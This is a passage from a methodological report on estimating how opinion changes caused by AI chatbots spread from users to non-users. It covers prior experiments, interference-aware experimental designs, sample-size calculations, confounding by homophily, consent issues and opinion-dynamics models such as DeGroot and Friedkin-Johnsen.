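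Political risk must have kept that rate down. Another reason, which also applies to chatbots, is that a roommate who has never heard of an event doesn't know to ask about it, so the informed student has to bring it up. Likewise, Anna's father can't ask about an argument he doesn't know the chatbot made. The events that most students learned about from foreign news were also the ones they were most likely to tell roommates about. If AI influence works the same way, a striking answer will persuade more users, and each of them will be more likely to pass it on. Spillover would then grow faster than the direct effect, so an analyst could not treat it as a fixed percentage of that effect.

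### Experiments that put AI into groups

The experiment by Proma and colleagues is probably the closest to a test of AI influence in a social network. Participants rated their belief in each political statement on a five-point scale before and after reading responses to it. In the treatment groups, a bot wrote one of the three responses. The researchers told the bot whether the statement was true, and it used news articles to write a message in a style meant to suit each participant.

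People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the accurate answer, compared with 0.10 points for people who saw only human responses. The bot's message replaced a human response, so the 0.25-point difference is the effect of reading the bot instead of one more person. One of the paper's tables reverses the 0.35 and 0.10, which makes the bot appear to have made people less accurate, but the row labels are probably swapped, since the text and figures both show that the bot helped.

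The bot also changed whom people followed, although the scoring problem described earlier makes the size of that change uncertain. About 70% of the participants who saw the bot followed it at least once, and more than half of those followed it in all three rounds. The bot's influence might have spread further if participants had kept talking in the networks they built, but the experiment ended there.

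The experiment can't show what happens to non-users, because everyone in the treatment groups read a message from the bot. They also saw human responses, but these came from people who had rated the statement at the same time, before the bot replied to them. The bot's arguments therefore had almost no chance to spread between people before the researchers measured the change in belief.

The experiment does show that non-users are hard to identify in practice. When Proma and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had interacted with a bot, only 51% of those who had interacted with one said yes, as did 22% of those who had not. A survey that asks people whether they have read AI-written text would put many of them in the wrong group.

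Other group experiments have the same limitation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 2,611 people spent ten minutes in small online groups discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot added arguments that nobody had yet raised. This widened the range of arguments in the discussion, which is evidence that AI can change what people talk about. But the researchers assigned the bot to whole groups, so every member of a group with a bot could read its messages, and nobody heard the new arguments only from another person.

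Experiments on AI persuasion stop even earlier in the chain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured only the opinions of the people in the conversation. Costello and colleagues went one step further by collecting posts that people wrote after talking to an AI, but those posts had no readers. Kalla randomized what a chatbot did for eight weeks, and Zhao and colleagues randomized access to AI for two weeks. Either study would have been a good opportunity to survey participants' friends, but both measured only the participants.

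No published experiment appears to have randomly given some people an AI system and then measured the opinions of their friends who did not get it, though one may exist in a field that uses different terms. For now, the claim that AI-induced opinion change spreads to non-users rests on two separate findings, that AI changes its users' opinions and that people sometimes influence one another. These findings make some spillover very likely, but they don't show how much.

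### AI-favoured words in human speech

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks and podcasts after the chatbot's release in late 2022. Some speakers may have picked up the words from other people without ever using ChatGPT.

Recordings can't settle this, because they don't show who used ChatGPT. A speaker who says "delve" may talk to the chatbot every day or be reading from notes it wrote. Some of the words may have been spreading anyway, because people can copy words they like from one another without AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which speakers used AI and whom each had listened to.

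Even clear evidence that AI-favoured words spread to people who don't use AI would tell us little about whether opinions do. People pick up vocabulary without noticing and have no reason to resist it, whereas a father who favours wind farms may argue back. Arguments, unlike words, also usually change when people retell them. The spread of AI-favoured words is therefore at most a reason to look for spillover, and should not be used to calculate a penalty.

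### Choosing a figure to borrow

Until someone measures opinion change among the friends of AI users, analysts have to take an estimate from another source. The Ugandan experiment is probably the best starting point for attitudes. It left people free to discuss the message or not, and two months later it surveyed people who had not seen it. Averaged over the four attitudes in the table, the views of viewers' friends and family shifted about 6% as much as the viewers' own. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a third.

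The Facebook figures are much higher. In 2010, having one more close friend who saw the banner had 57% as much effect on whether a person voted as seeing the banner directly. In 2012, the figure was about 42%. But these figures are for voting, and nearly all the people affected through friends had also seen the banner themselves. For opinions, the figures are more reasonable as a high scenario than as a best guess. The results from same-party television discussions are higher still, and they apply only to people who are certain to have the conversation.

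The Ugandan sample included 2.2 friends or relatives for every viewer. If a chatbot had the same ratio of non-users to users, a share of 6% would add about 13% to the total change in users, and a share of one third would add about 73%. This range leaves out non-users who have no friends or relatives who use the chatbot. It also assumes that people talk about what a chatbot told them as much as Ugandan villagers talked about a short drama. They might talk about it more, since many chatbot users choose the subject themselves, or less, since nobody else saw the same conversation.

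## Designing an experiment when people influence each other

To avoid borrowing a spillover figure from Ugandan villages or Facebook, a developer has to run an experiment on the AI system itself. Companies usually test online products with an A/B test, in which they give the product to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from everyone else and compare the two groups. This works only if a person's opinion doesn't depend on which group other people are in.

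A standard A/B test assumes what statisticians call no interference, meaning that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) compares such a test to watching two parallel universes, one in which everyone has the new feature and one in which nobody does. The comparison is nearly accurate when a search engine tests a colour scheme, because the colours one person sees don't affect how long another person stays on the site. But if Anna gets the chatbot and passes on some of its influence to her father at dinner, his opinion no longer shows what he would have thought without the chatbot, even though he is in the control group.

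A company can avoid most of this contamination by giving the chatbot to only 1% of people, since few people in the control group will then know a user. But the test measures the chatbot's effect on someone surrounded by non-users, which may differ from its effect once half the town uses it.

### Four effects

*Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) gives the standard formal definitions of the direct, spillover and overall effects, and of a fourth, the total effect on users. The definitions apply to people in separate clusters, such as towns, with many ties within each cluster and few or none between clusters. Let *Y*(1, *p*) be the average opinion of users in clusters where a share *p* of people use the AI, and *Y*(0, *p*) the average opinion of non-users in the same clusters. *Y*(0, 0) is the average opinion in clusters where nobody uses the AI.

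In an invented example, people in clusters without the AI average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In clusters where half the people use it, users average 56 and non-users average 52.

| Effect | Comparison | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users with non-users in the same clusters | *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*) | 56 − 52 = 4 |
| Spillover | Non-users with people in clusters without the AI | *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 52 − 50 = 2 |
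| Total | Users with people in clusters without the AI | *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 56 − 50 = 6 |
| Overall | Everyone in AI clusters with everyone in clusters without it | *p* × *Y*(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 54 − 50 = 4 |

Names for these effects vary between papers, so anyone checking another team's work should look at the formulas. Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover effect the "indirect effect". *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) uses "total causal effect" for what the table calls the overall effect.

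An A/B test inside the AI clusters would find the direct effect of 4, which equals the overall effect only by coincidence. A penalty that applied the A/B figure to the half of people who are users would come to 4 × 0.5 = 2 points per person, half of the overall effect. The non-users' shift accounts for one of the two missing points. The other comes from the users, who moved by 6 because they heard from other users as well as from the AI. A developer who added only the non-users' shift to this penalty would still miss a quarter of the total.

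Spillover can also run the other way. Suppose the AI's arguments irritate non-users who hear them from their neighbours, so that non-users average 47 instead of 52. The direct effect is now 9, but the overall effect is only 1.5, so a penalty based on the A/B test would charge 4.5 per head, three times the overall effect. Baird and colleagues give the example of a job training scheme that creates no jobs. Its graduates do better than their neighbours only because they take jobs the neighbours would have had.

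*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that an overall effect is defined only for a particular way of assigning people. The 4-point effect in the example applies to towns where half the people use the AI. If spillover were proportional to the share of users, the overall effect would be 0.8 points at a share of 10% and 7.2 at 90%. But spillover may not be proportional. Measles vaccination substantially protects unvaccinated people only once most people are vaccinated, and an unusual opinion might similarly spread slowly until enough people hold it for others to feel safe agreeing.

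### Varying the share of users from town to town

Two-stage randomization estimates all four effects. Researchers first randomly assign each cluster a share of users, such as 0%, 25% or 75%, and then randomly choose which people in the cluster get the AI. They estimate the spillover by comparing non-users in the 25% and 75% clusters with people in the 0% clusters, where nobody gets the AI.

In the simplest version, some clusters get no AI, and the same share of people get it in each of the others. Baird and colleagues find that a researcher who cares equally about the effects on users and non-users should set that share at one half and keep between 41% and 50% of the clusters free of the AI. The exact percentage depends on how similar people in the same cluster are. The design needs this many clusters without the AI because researchers compare both users and non-users with the people in them.

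Adding a second positive share shows whether spillover grows as use spreads, but makes the average effects less precise. For 100 clusters of ten people, Baird and colleagues calculate that a compromise design would use shares of 0%, 21% and 88%. Its standard errors for the average effects are 7% to 13% larger than those of the simplest design. That seems worthwhile for a developer whose product is still gaining users, since an estimate made at today's share will soon be out of date. A developer who only wanted to know how spillover changes with the share could leave out the 0% clusters, but would then have no estimate of the overall effect to put in a penalty.

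Researchers can offer people an AI system but can't make them use it. The comparison still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of the offer. Researchers can also easily miscalculate the share of a community offered treatment if they count only the people in their sample. Baird and colleagues describe an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so the true share was 20%. Similarly, if researchers recruit a quarter of a town and give half of those recruits a chatbot, one person in eight in the town has it.

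Such trials are feasible, though *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that they are rare. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* describes a plan to randomly assign each of 176 villages in rural Honduras one of eight shares of people to target with a health programme. The plan also compares choosing those people at random with choosing them by their position in the village's social network. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a two-stage trial in Honduran villages. It assumes that people influence others only within their own village, and that only the share of treated households matters.

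Under the second assumption, it makes no difference whether a user is the closest friend of Anna's father or someone he has never met. Researchers can estimate the direct and spillover effects without this assumption, but *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that they then need another assumption to calculate a valid margin of error. The first assumption is harder to defend for AI. Isolated villages suit a health programme, but people discuss politics online with friends in other towns. Two-stage randomization is therefore the best choice where most of the relevant conversation stays inside an institution, such as a school or a workplace that buys the AI for its staff.

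### Dividing up a connected network

On a social media platform, chains of friends connect almost everyone, so there are no separate towns to randomize. In graph cluster randomization, researchers use a map of these connections to divide the network into groups with many ties within them and few between them. They then give the AI to everyone in some groups, chosen at random, and to nobody in the others.

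Tossing one coin per cluster makes it more likely that a person's surroundings resemble one of the two universes. If researchers tossed a coin for each person separately, someone with ten friends would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the AI along with all ten of them. If those 11 people belonged to three clusters, the chance would be 1 in 8. Ugander and colleagues proved that with separate coin tosses, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of friends people have. With well-chosen clusters, it grows only linearly, provided that the number of people within reach doesn't rise too steeply with each extra step through the network.

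Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) worked out how much of the true effect this design captures in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*. In a model where each person's use adds a fixed amount to everyone else's opinion, the estimate includes influence within clusters but not between them. To continue the invented example, suppose that if everyone used the AI, each person would move by 8 points, 4 from their own use and 4 from other people's. Assigning each person by a separate coin toss would give an estimate of 4. Assigning whole clusters that contained three quarters of the influence between people would give 4 + 3 = 7.

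Larger clusters contain more of the influence but leave fewer units to compare, which makes the estimate noisier. Eckles and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people with about ten ties each. With tight-knit groups and fairly strong influence, clustering reduced the typical error by about 40%. In networks with few tight-knit groups and weak influence, it sometimes made the error larger. A developer who expects little spillover may therefore get a more accurate estimate without clustering.

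This form of clustering has a serious drawback for studying non-users, because everyone in an AI cluster gets the AI. It compares everyone using the AI with nobody using it. Eckles and colleagues suggest "hole punching", in which researchers switch the assignment of a few randomly chosen people in each cluster. Researchers can then measure the spillover on the few people without the AI in clusters of users, and the effect of the AI alone on the few users in clusters without it.

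Researchers can also check whether they need clusters at all by assigning part of the network by cluster and part by individual coin tosses. If the two parts gave estimates of 7 and 4, as in the example, the gap would be evidence of interference. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) builds on this earlier proposal by combining the two estimates to remove the bias that remains in the clustered one.

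A cluster can be as small as one central person and that person's contacts. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (Liu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) divides a network into clusters of this kind and randomizes them. In simulations and two applications, this gave more precise estimates than existing designs. But researchers still need a map of the whole network, which a platform has and an AI company usually doesn't.

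### Recruiting users together with their friends

Anna's chatbot company wouldn't need a map if it asked her whom she talks to. Researchers recruit users, ask each to name a few friends or relatives who don't use the AI, and randomly give the AI to only some of the users. They then survey everyone. The spillover effect is the difference in opinions between the friends and relatives of users who got the AI and those of users who didn't.

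HIV researchers have used the design for years. In the HPTN 037 trial, they taught people who inject drugs how to reduce risky behaviour and encouraged them to pass on what they had learned. The researchers also followed the people with whom these participants injected drugs or had sex. An AI trial should recruit people in the same way but not encourage them to pass anything on, because it has to measure how often users raise a topic on their own.

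Fang, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference*, give the overall effect for groups of one user and *n* friends as

*overall effect = (effect on the user + n × effect on each friend) ÷ (n + 1)*

If Anna's use moved her by 5 points and each of three friends by 1, the overall effect would be (5 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2 points. This is an average for the recruited groups. A town has a different ratio of users to non-users, and many of its non-users know several users or none, so a penalty can't use this figure directly. The experiment estimates the effect on a person when one of their contacts gets the AI, and the analyst needs a model of the network to estimate the effect across a town.

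Fang and colleagues assume that no friend is connected to a second user in the study and that influence travels only one step, so the father's colleagues can be ignored. The one-step assumption is reasonable when researchers survey friends soon after the conversation with the AI, before the opinion has had time to spread further. Eckles and colleagues point out that it becomes less plausible as time passes, since Anna's father can pass the opinion on to others just as she passed it to him.

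For most AI developers, this is probably the best design to start with. It measures the people of interest directly, works when users are scattered across a country, and doesn't require anyone to withhold a product from a whole town.

### Weighting people by their chance of exposure

Whatever the design, sociable people are more likely than others to have a friend who uses the AI. Comparing non-users who have such a friend with non-users who don't can therefore show spillover where there is none. Suppose half of a population have one friend each and average 40 on some question, while the other half have five friends each and average 60. A coin toss decides whether each person gets the AI, and the AI has no effect on anyone. About 50% of non-users with one friend have a friend with the AI, compared with 97% of non-users with five. Non-users who have a friend with the AI then average 53, and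 those who don't average 41. An analyst could easily mistake this 12-point gap for a large spillover effect.

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, show how to remove this error. The researchers first define an exposure mapping, a rule that uses the list of who got the AI to assign each person to a category. A simple mapping has four categories, based on whether a person uses the AI and whether any of their friends do. Because the researchers ran the lottery, they can calculate each person's chance of landing in each category, or estimate it by simulating the lottery thousands of times. They then weight each person's answer by one divided by the chance of the category that person landed in. A non-user who has many friends, none of them with the AI, is rare and gets a large weight, to stand in for similar people who did have a friend with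 the AI.

Researchers can use this method with almost any lottery, as long as they know the relevant ties. Aronow and Samii applied it to a programme against conflict in American schools, which randomly selected schools and then the students within them who took part. But a few people with huge weights can dominate the result, and researchers have to leave out of the comparison anyone with no chance of being in one of the categories, such as a person with no friends, who can never have a friend who uses the AI.

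The mapping must also be right. If two friends who use the AI have twice the effect of one, a mapping that only records whether a person has at least one such friend will miss the difference. The data can't fully determine which mapping is correct, so a careful analyst will report results for several.

Researchers who care mainly about spillover can design the lottery to suit this analysis. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) recommends assignments that make the people surveyed differ as much as possible in how many treated contacts they have, while spreading those differences widely through the sample. Spreading them widely guards against a result that depends on a few neighbourhoods whose residents all changed their minds for some other reason.

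### How many people the experiment needs

Spillover from everyday chatbot use may be too small for any realistic experiment to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of a simple two-arm experiment needs about

*people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²*

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. If non-users move a fifth as far as the users in Kalla's natural-exposure experiment, who moved by 0.034 standard deviations, *d* is 0.0068 and each arm needs about 339,000 non-users.

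Randomizing whole clusters, such as towns, requires an even larger sample. People in the same town resemble one another, so surveying another person there adds less information than surveying someone in a new town. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between clusters. If it is 0.05 and researchers survey 50 people per cluster, the sample must be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, or about 1.17 million people per arm in more than 23,000 clusters. That assumes everyone surveyed in the AI clusters is a non-user. If half are users, the formula of Baird and colleagues gives about 1.33 million. Surveying more people per town hardly helps, because each arm would need about 17,000 towns even with an unlimited number of people surveyed in each.

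The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the assumed effect quadruples the sample. The table compares Kalla's natural-exposure result with the 0.36 standard deviations produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. For each, it shows the sample required if non-users move a fifth as far as users, and if they move only 6% as far, as in the Ugandan villages.

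| Users' exposure | Non-users' shift relative to users' | Effect on non-users (standard deviations) | Non-users per arm, randomized singly | Non-users per arm, in clusters of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One fifth | 0.0068 | 339,000 | 1.17 million |
| Natural | 6% | 0.0020 | 3.8 million | 13 million |
| One open conversation | One fifth | 0.072 | 3,000 | 10,400 |
| One open conversation | 6% | 0.022 | 33,600 | 116,000 |

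The Facebook experiments reached such numbers by using voting records, but asking a million people for their opinion of nuclear power would cost far more.

A more realistic plan is to give some users an open conversation about the topic and survey their friends. Suppose each user names three friends, and the opinions of one user's friends have a correlation of 0.2. The multiplier is only 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so about 1,400 users and 4,200 friends per arm would be enough to detect a shift among the friends one fifth as large as the users'. If the friends' shift were only a tenth as large as the users', the experiment would need four times as many people. The analyst would still have to combine the result with a separate estimate of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

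Two changes to the design could reduce these numbers considerably. The first is to survey friends both before and after the conversation. If a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes about 64% of the unexplained variation and cuts the required sample by the same proportion. The second is to assign each user one of ten topics at random and ask every friend about all ten. Each friend then serves as a control on the nine topics the user did not discuss with the AI, and it is hard to guess which answer the researchers are studying. This second change works only if persuasion on one topic does not change opinions on the others.

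### Errors and their direction

Most of the common failures make spillover look smaller than it is, so a finding of no spillover deserves particular suspicion. If clusters leak, people in the towns without the AI hear from users elsewhere, and their opinions shift in the same direction. In the invented example, a leak that raised those towns from 50 to 50.5 would reduce the estimated spillover from 2 to 1.5 and the estimated overall effect from 4 to 3.5. The estimated direct effect would still be 4, because it comes from comparing people within the same towns.

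Missing ties cause a similar error when researchers recruit users with their friends. Weinstein and Nevo (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference*, consider friends who also know a second user in the study. If the effect is the same for every friend, and knowing two people who got the AI has no more effect than knowing one, the usual estimate equals the true spillover multiplied by (1 − π) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a given user gets the AI and π is the average chance that a friend knows at least one person who got it.

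When *p* is 0.5, a friend who knows only the user who named them has a π of 0.5, and the estimate is correct. If every friend knows one more user in the study, π rises to 0.75 and the estimate falls to half the true value. If a fifth of friends do, it is 10% too low. Recruiting users who live far apart is an easy way to limit this overlap.

The estimate of the direct effect can be wrong in either direction if users in the study know one another. It is too high if the AI has more effect on people whose friends also use it, and too low if it has less. An underestimate seems more likely for persuasion, since Anna learns less from the chatbot if a friend has already told her its best arguments. For HPTN 037, though, Weinstein and Nevo found that ignoring the hidden ties may have overstated the direct effect and understated the spillover. They recommend recalculating the results under a range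 of assumptions about missing ties, and narrowing that range by asking participants afterwards whom they know. *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials* (Chao, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2023) corrects for wrongly recorded ties in a similar way, using a smaller dataset in which the true ties are known.

Control participants may also use a rival AI, which is a problem for some research questions but not others. To measure what one company's chatbot adds when others are already available, researchers should let the control group use whichever rivals it would have used anyway. If they want to measure how AI in general changes opinion, rival use hides much of the effect. Two chatbots with the same lean could each appear harmless because people denied one would get the same arguments from the other. If control participants secretly use the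 chatbot being tested, for instance through a relative's account, this biases the estimate towards zero for either question. Researchers should therefore record which AI systems participants and their friends use.

Switching the AI on and off for the same people may save money, but a person's earlier treatment can interfere with their later outcomes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a user's prompts and a model's answers at one time affect how both behave later. Part of the AI's effect may also last into the "off" periods, as in the experiment with X's feed, so the comparison would usually understate the effect.

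### Influence or similarity

A developer can't replace the experiment with chat logs and public posts, because the friends of users may well change their opinions more than other people do even if nobody influences anybody. People choose friends who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and friends also live in the same places and read the same news. The economist Charles Manski called the resulting similarities correlated effects, to distinguish them from influence.

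Suppose a newspaper series on reactor safety moves each of its readers by 5 points. People interested in energy are more likely to read it, to ask a chatbot about nuclear power and to have friends who share the interest. If 60% of chatbot users' friends read the series but only 20% of other people do, the friends will move (0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 points further than other people on average. This difference equals the spillover in the invented example, even though the chatbot has influenced none of the friends.

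*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that similarity and influence can't in general be told apart without strong assumptions. It also gives simple examples in which a popular test based on one-sided friendships detects influence where there is none. If Anna names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, Ben should influence Anna more than she influences him, so a stronger statistical link from Ben to Anna looks like proof of influence.

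Adjusting for age, education and party helps only if these capture everything that brought the friends together. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and then both gain weight because of their injuries. A researcher who didn't know about the injuries would conclude that one student had influenced the other. Data detailed enough to rule out every such cause are expensive and rarely available.

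This error usually exaggerates spillover, though it can hide spillover if users and their friends are exposed to something that pushes the other way. Randomizing who gets the AI solves the problem, because the assignment is then unrelated to anyone's interests or choice of friends. So does a laboratory experiment in which researchers also decide who talks to whom. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* uses laboratory data for this reason, though such data can't show how often people would talk in everyday life. Chat logs are still useful for estimating how often users discuss a topic with the AI, because that requires no claim about influence.

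### Consent from people who never use the AI

Anna can agree to take part in an experiment, but her father will hear the chatbot's arguments whether or not he has agreed. If researchers survey him, they can ask for his consent. *Network-cycle motif participation is associated with individual and collective wealth*, a study of 176 Honduran villages, obtained informed consent from everyone it surveyed. But researchers can't get consent from every person a user might talk to, and residents of a town can't practically opt out one at a time.

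This matters more when the experiment exposes people to influence they wouldn't otherwise meet. Giving some people free access to a chatbot already on sale adds little to what their relatives already meet. Instructing a chatbot to push one side of a political question is more intrusive, and a large experiment of this kind shortly before a vote could affect the result. Researchers could reduce the risk by having the AI argue for opposite sides with different users, so the average opinion in the town should hardly move. They would then measure whether each user's friends moved towards the side that user had heard.

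Experiments on spillover should not use false claims. Costello and colleagues could correct the false claims about conspiracy theories because they knew exactly who had heard them. In an experiment on spillover, a user might repeat a false claim to people whom the researchers never identify, and a correction sent to the user might not reach all of them.

Asking users to name their friends raises a privacy problem, because the researchers would receive people's personal details from someone else. They can instead ask Anna to forward an invitation to her father, who then decides whether to give his name. Some friends will not accept, and if more accept in one group than in the other, the comparison is no longer fair. Researchers should therefore enrol the friends before the lottery decides which users get the AI.

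The invitation also has to be honest without revealing so much that it changes how people behave. If it mentions a chatbot and nuclear power, Anna's father will probably ask her about both. The researchers could instead invite people to a study of how people form opinions on ten public issues, and explain the study fully at the end. That invitation is accurate and less likely to start the conversation the researchers want to observe.

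## Projecting the spread with models of opinion change

An experiment that recruits users with their friends can show how far the friends' opinions move, but not what happens when Anna's father talks to a colleague, or where everyone's opinions will be in two years. To estimate those, analysts use models of opinion change, which are formulas for how one person's opinion responds to other people's. The choice of formula can matter more than any number in it. In some standard models, people who don't use the AI drift towards its position, while in others the same influence can move them away from it or leave their opinions unchanged.

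Three people are enough to show the differences. Anna (A) talks to her father (B), and he talks to a colleague (C) whom Anna has never met. Only Anna uses the chatbot. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known averaging model in 1974. In each round of conversation, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to:

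*x*(*t* + 1) = *W x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the list of everyone's opinions after *t* rounds, and *W* is the influence matrix, a table of how much weight each person gives to each other person. Every row sums to 1.

| | Weight on Anna | Weight on her father | Weight on the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Her father | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The colleague | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose all three start at 0.50 and the chatbot moves Anna to 0.70. After one round of conversation, Anna is at 0.60, her father is at 0.55 and the colleague is still at 0.50. After two rounds, they are at 0.575, 0.55 and 0.525. The remaining gaps halve with each further round, and everyone ends at 0.55. The chatbot's push of 0.20 on Anna has become a lasting shift of 0.05 for all three, including the colleague, who has never met her.

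An analyst can calculate the final opinion without simulating any rounds. It is the average of the starting opinions, weighted by each person's long-run influence. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives these weights as the list *z* that satisfies *Wᵀz* = *z*, where *Wᵀ* is the influence matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This means that a person's weight is the sum of their listeners' weights, each multiplied by how much that listener relies on the person. For Anna, her father and the colleague, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the father had used the chatbot instead of Anna, the same push of 0.2 would have moved everyone by 0.10, because two people listen to him and only one listens to her.

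*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives the condition under which everyone ends up agreeing, whatever their starting opinions. After enough rounds, any two people must both give some weight, directly or through others, to the same person. This condition fails if the network contains groups that ignore each other, and each group can then settle on its own opinion. It can also fail if nobody gives any weight to their own opinion. For example, if Anna and the colleague copied her father while he copied the average of theirs, the opinions would swap back and forth for ever.

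In a large network, changing one person's opinion has little effect on the group. If 1,000 people have equal influence weights, moving one of them by 0.2 eventually moves everyone by 0.0002. The 2018 paper *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* summarizes a result by Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson that people who average in this way can reach precise estimates in large networks as long as nobody is too prominent. Individual errors cancel out, but not the errors from a chatbot that leans the same way with everyone. If it moved 500 of the 1,000 people by 0.2 in the same direction, the whole network would settle 0.1 away from where it otherwise would have.

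### An adviser that never changes its position

So far the chatbot has influenced Anna only once. Suppose instead that she consults it in every round and it always argues for 0.90. She gives it a weight of 0.1, which she subtracts from the weight on her own opinion. Her father and his colleague never use it. In DeGroot's model, all three still end up at 0.90, because the chatbot's position is the only one that never changes. They get halfway there in about 30 rounds. With a smaller weight, they would still end up at 0.90, but more slowly.

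Losing interest in the chatbot may not stop Anna from adopting its opinion. Hegselmann and Krause work through a case in which one person never listens and the other listens less and less. If Anna talked only to the chatbot and gave its opinion a weight of 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, she would still end up at its position. If the weights fell faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, she would stop halfway between her starting opinion and the chatbot's.

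This result is as much a reason to doubt the model as to worry about chatbots. In DeGroot's model, a single newspaper with a fixed editorial line would also eventually convert an entire country, which newspapers have not done. The model includes nothing that holds people to their own views.

### Stubbornness and total influence

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added such an anchor in 1990. In their model, a person's opinion in each round is partly their own starting opinion and partly the weighted average of what they hear:

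*x*(*t* + 1) = λ*x*(0) + (1 − λ)*W x*(*t*)

Stubbornness, λ, is the weight that people keep on their starting opinion. At λ = 0 this is DeGroot's model, and at λ = 1 nobody changes their opinion. Some papers, including the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025), instead use λ for openness to influence, so anyone checking another team's code should confirm which definition it uses.

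Let λ be 0.5 for all three people, and let each of them listen equally to the people they know and give no further weight to their own current opinion. Anna and the colleague so listen only to her father, and he listens equally to both of them. If the chatbot raises Anna's starting opinion from 0.50 to 0.70, the three never fully agree, and their opinions settle at 0.617 for Anna, 0.533 for her father and 0.517 for the colleague. Anna keeps more than half of her shift, her father gains 0.033 and the colleague gains 0.017.

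Once opinions have settled, another round changes nothing, so *x*(*t* + 1) and *x*(*t*) are the same. Solving the equation for this final opinion gives

*final opinions* = *V x*(0), where *V* = λ[*I* − (1 − λ)*W*]⁻¹

and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, give the general version, in which each person has their own stubbornness. The matrix *V* shows how much each starting opinion contributes to each final one, through every possible chain of conversations.

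| | Anna's starting opinion | Her father's starting opinion | The colleague's starting opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anna's final opinion | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Share of her father's final opinion | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Share of the colleague's final opinion | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Total influence (sum of the column) | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

The bottom row shows each person's total influence, which is the summed change in everyone's final opinion, including that person's own, per unit of change in the person's starting opinion. Moving Anna's starting opinion by 0.2 changes the three final opinions by 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.167 in total. Moving her father's by the same amount changes them by 0.267. A penalty needs these totals to count people the developer never observes. Friedkin and colleagues use the average of each column instead of the sum and call it influence centrality,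 so multiplying their figures by the size of the group gives total influence.

When people are more stubborn, the change spreads less far. If λ were 0.8, Anna's father would move by 0.017 instead of 0.033, and the colleague by only 0.003. An anchor also limits the influence of an adviser that never changes its position. Suppose λ is 0.5 again and Anna divides her listening equally between her father and a chatbot that always argues for 0.90. Her opinion settles at 0.608, her father's at 0.531 and the colleague's at 0.515, however long she keeps consulting the chatbot.

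But the anchors may not stay fixed. If each person's opinion at the end of one discussion becomes their anchor for the next, the influence spreads further each time. After a second discussion, the colleague's shift rises from 0.017 to 0.031, and after many discussions all three people are 0.05 above where they began, as in DeGroot's model. Long-run projections therefore depend heavily on how often people reset their anchors, and there is little evidence on how often they do.

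### What the AI moves, and when to measure it

The example assumed that the chatbot moved Anna's anchor, her starting opinion. If it had changed only her current opinion and left her anchor at 0.50, she and everyone else would have returned to 0.50. Probably only some of the change reaches the anchor. In the British experiments, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, which suggests that a short conversation moves people's anchors much less than the answers they give straight afterwards. Conversations with other people may have caused part of that fading. An analyst who cuts the anchor's shift by the full 86% and then lets the model pull Anna's opinion back towards the father's would count the effect of those conversations twice.

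Each row of *V* sums to 1, because a final opinion is a weighted average of starting opinions. For *n* people, the column sums therefore add up to *n*, so average total influence is always 1. If users have average influence, talking moves the change from users to non-users without adding to it. The total change grows only if users are more influential than average, like Anna's father, and shrinks if they are less influential, like Anna.

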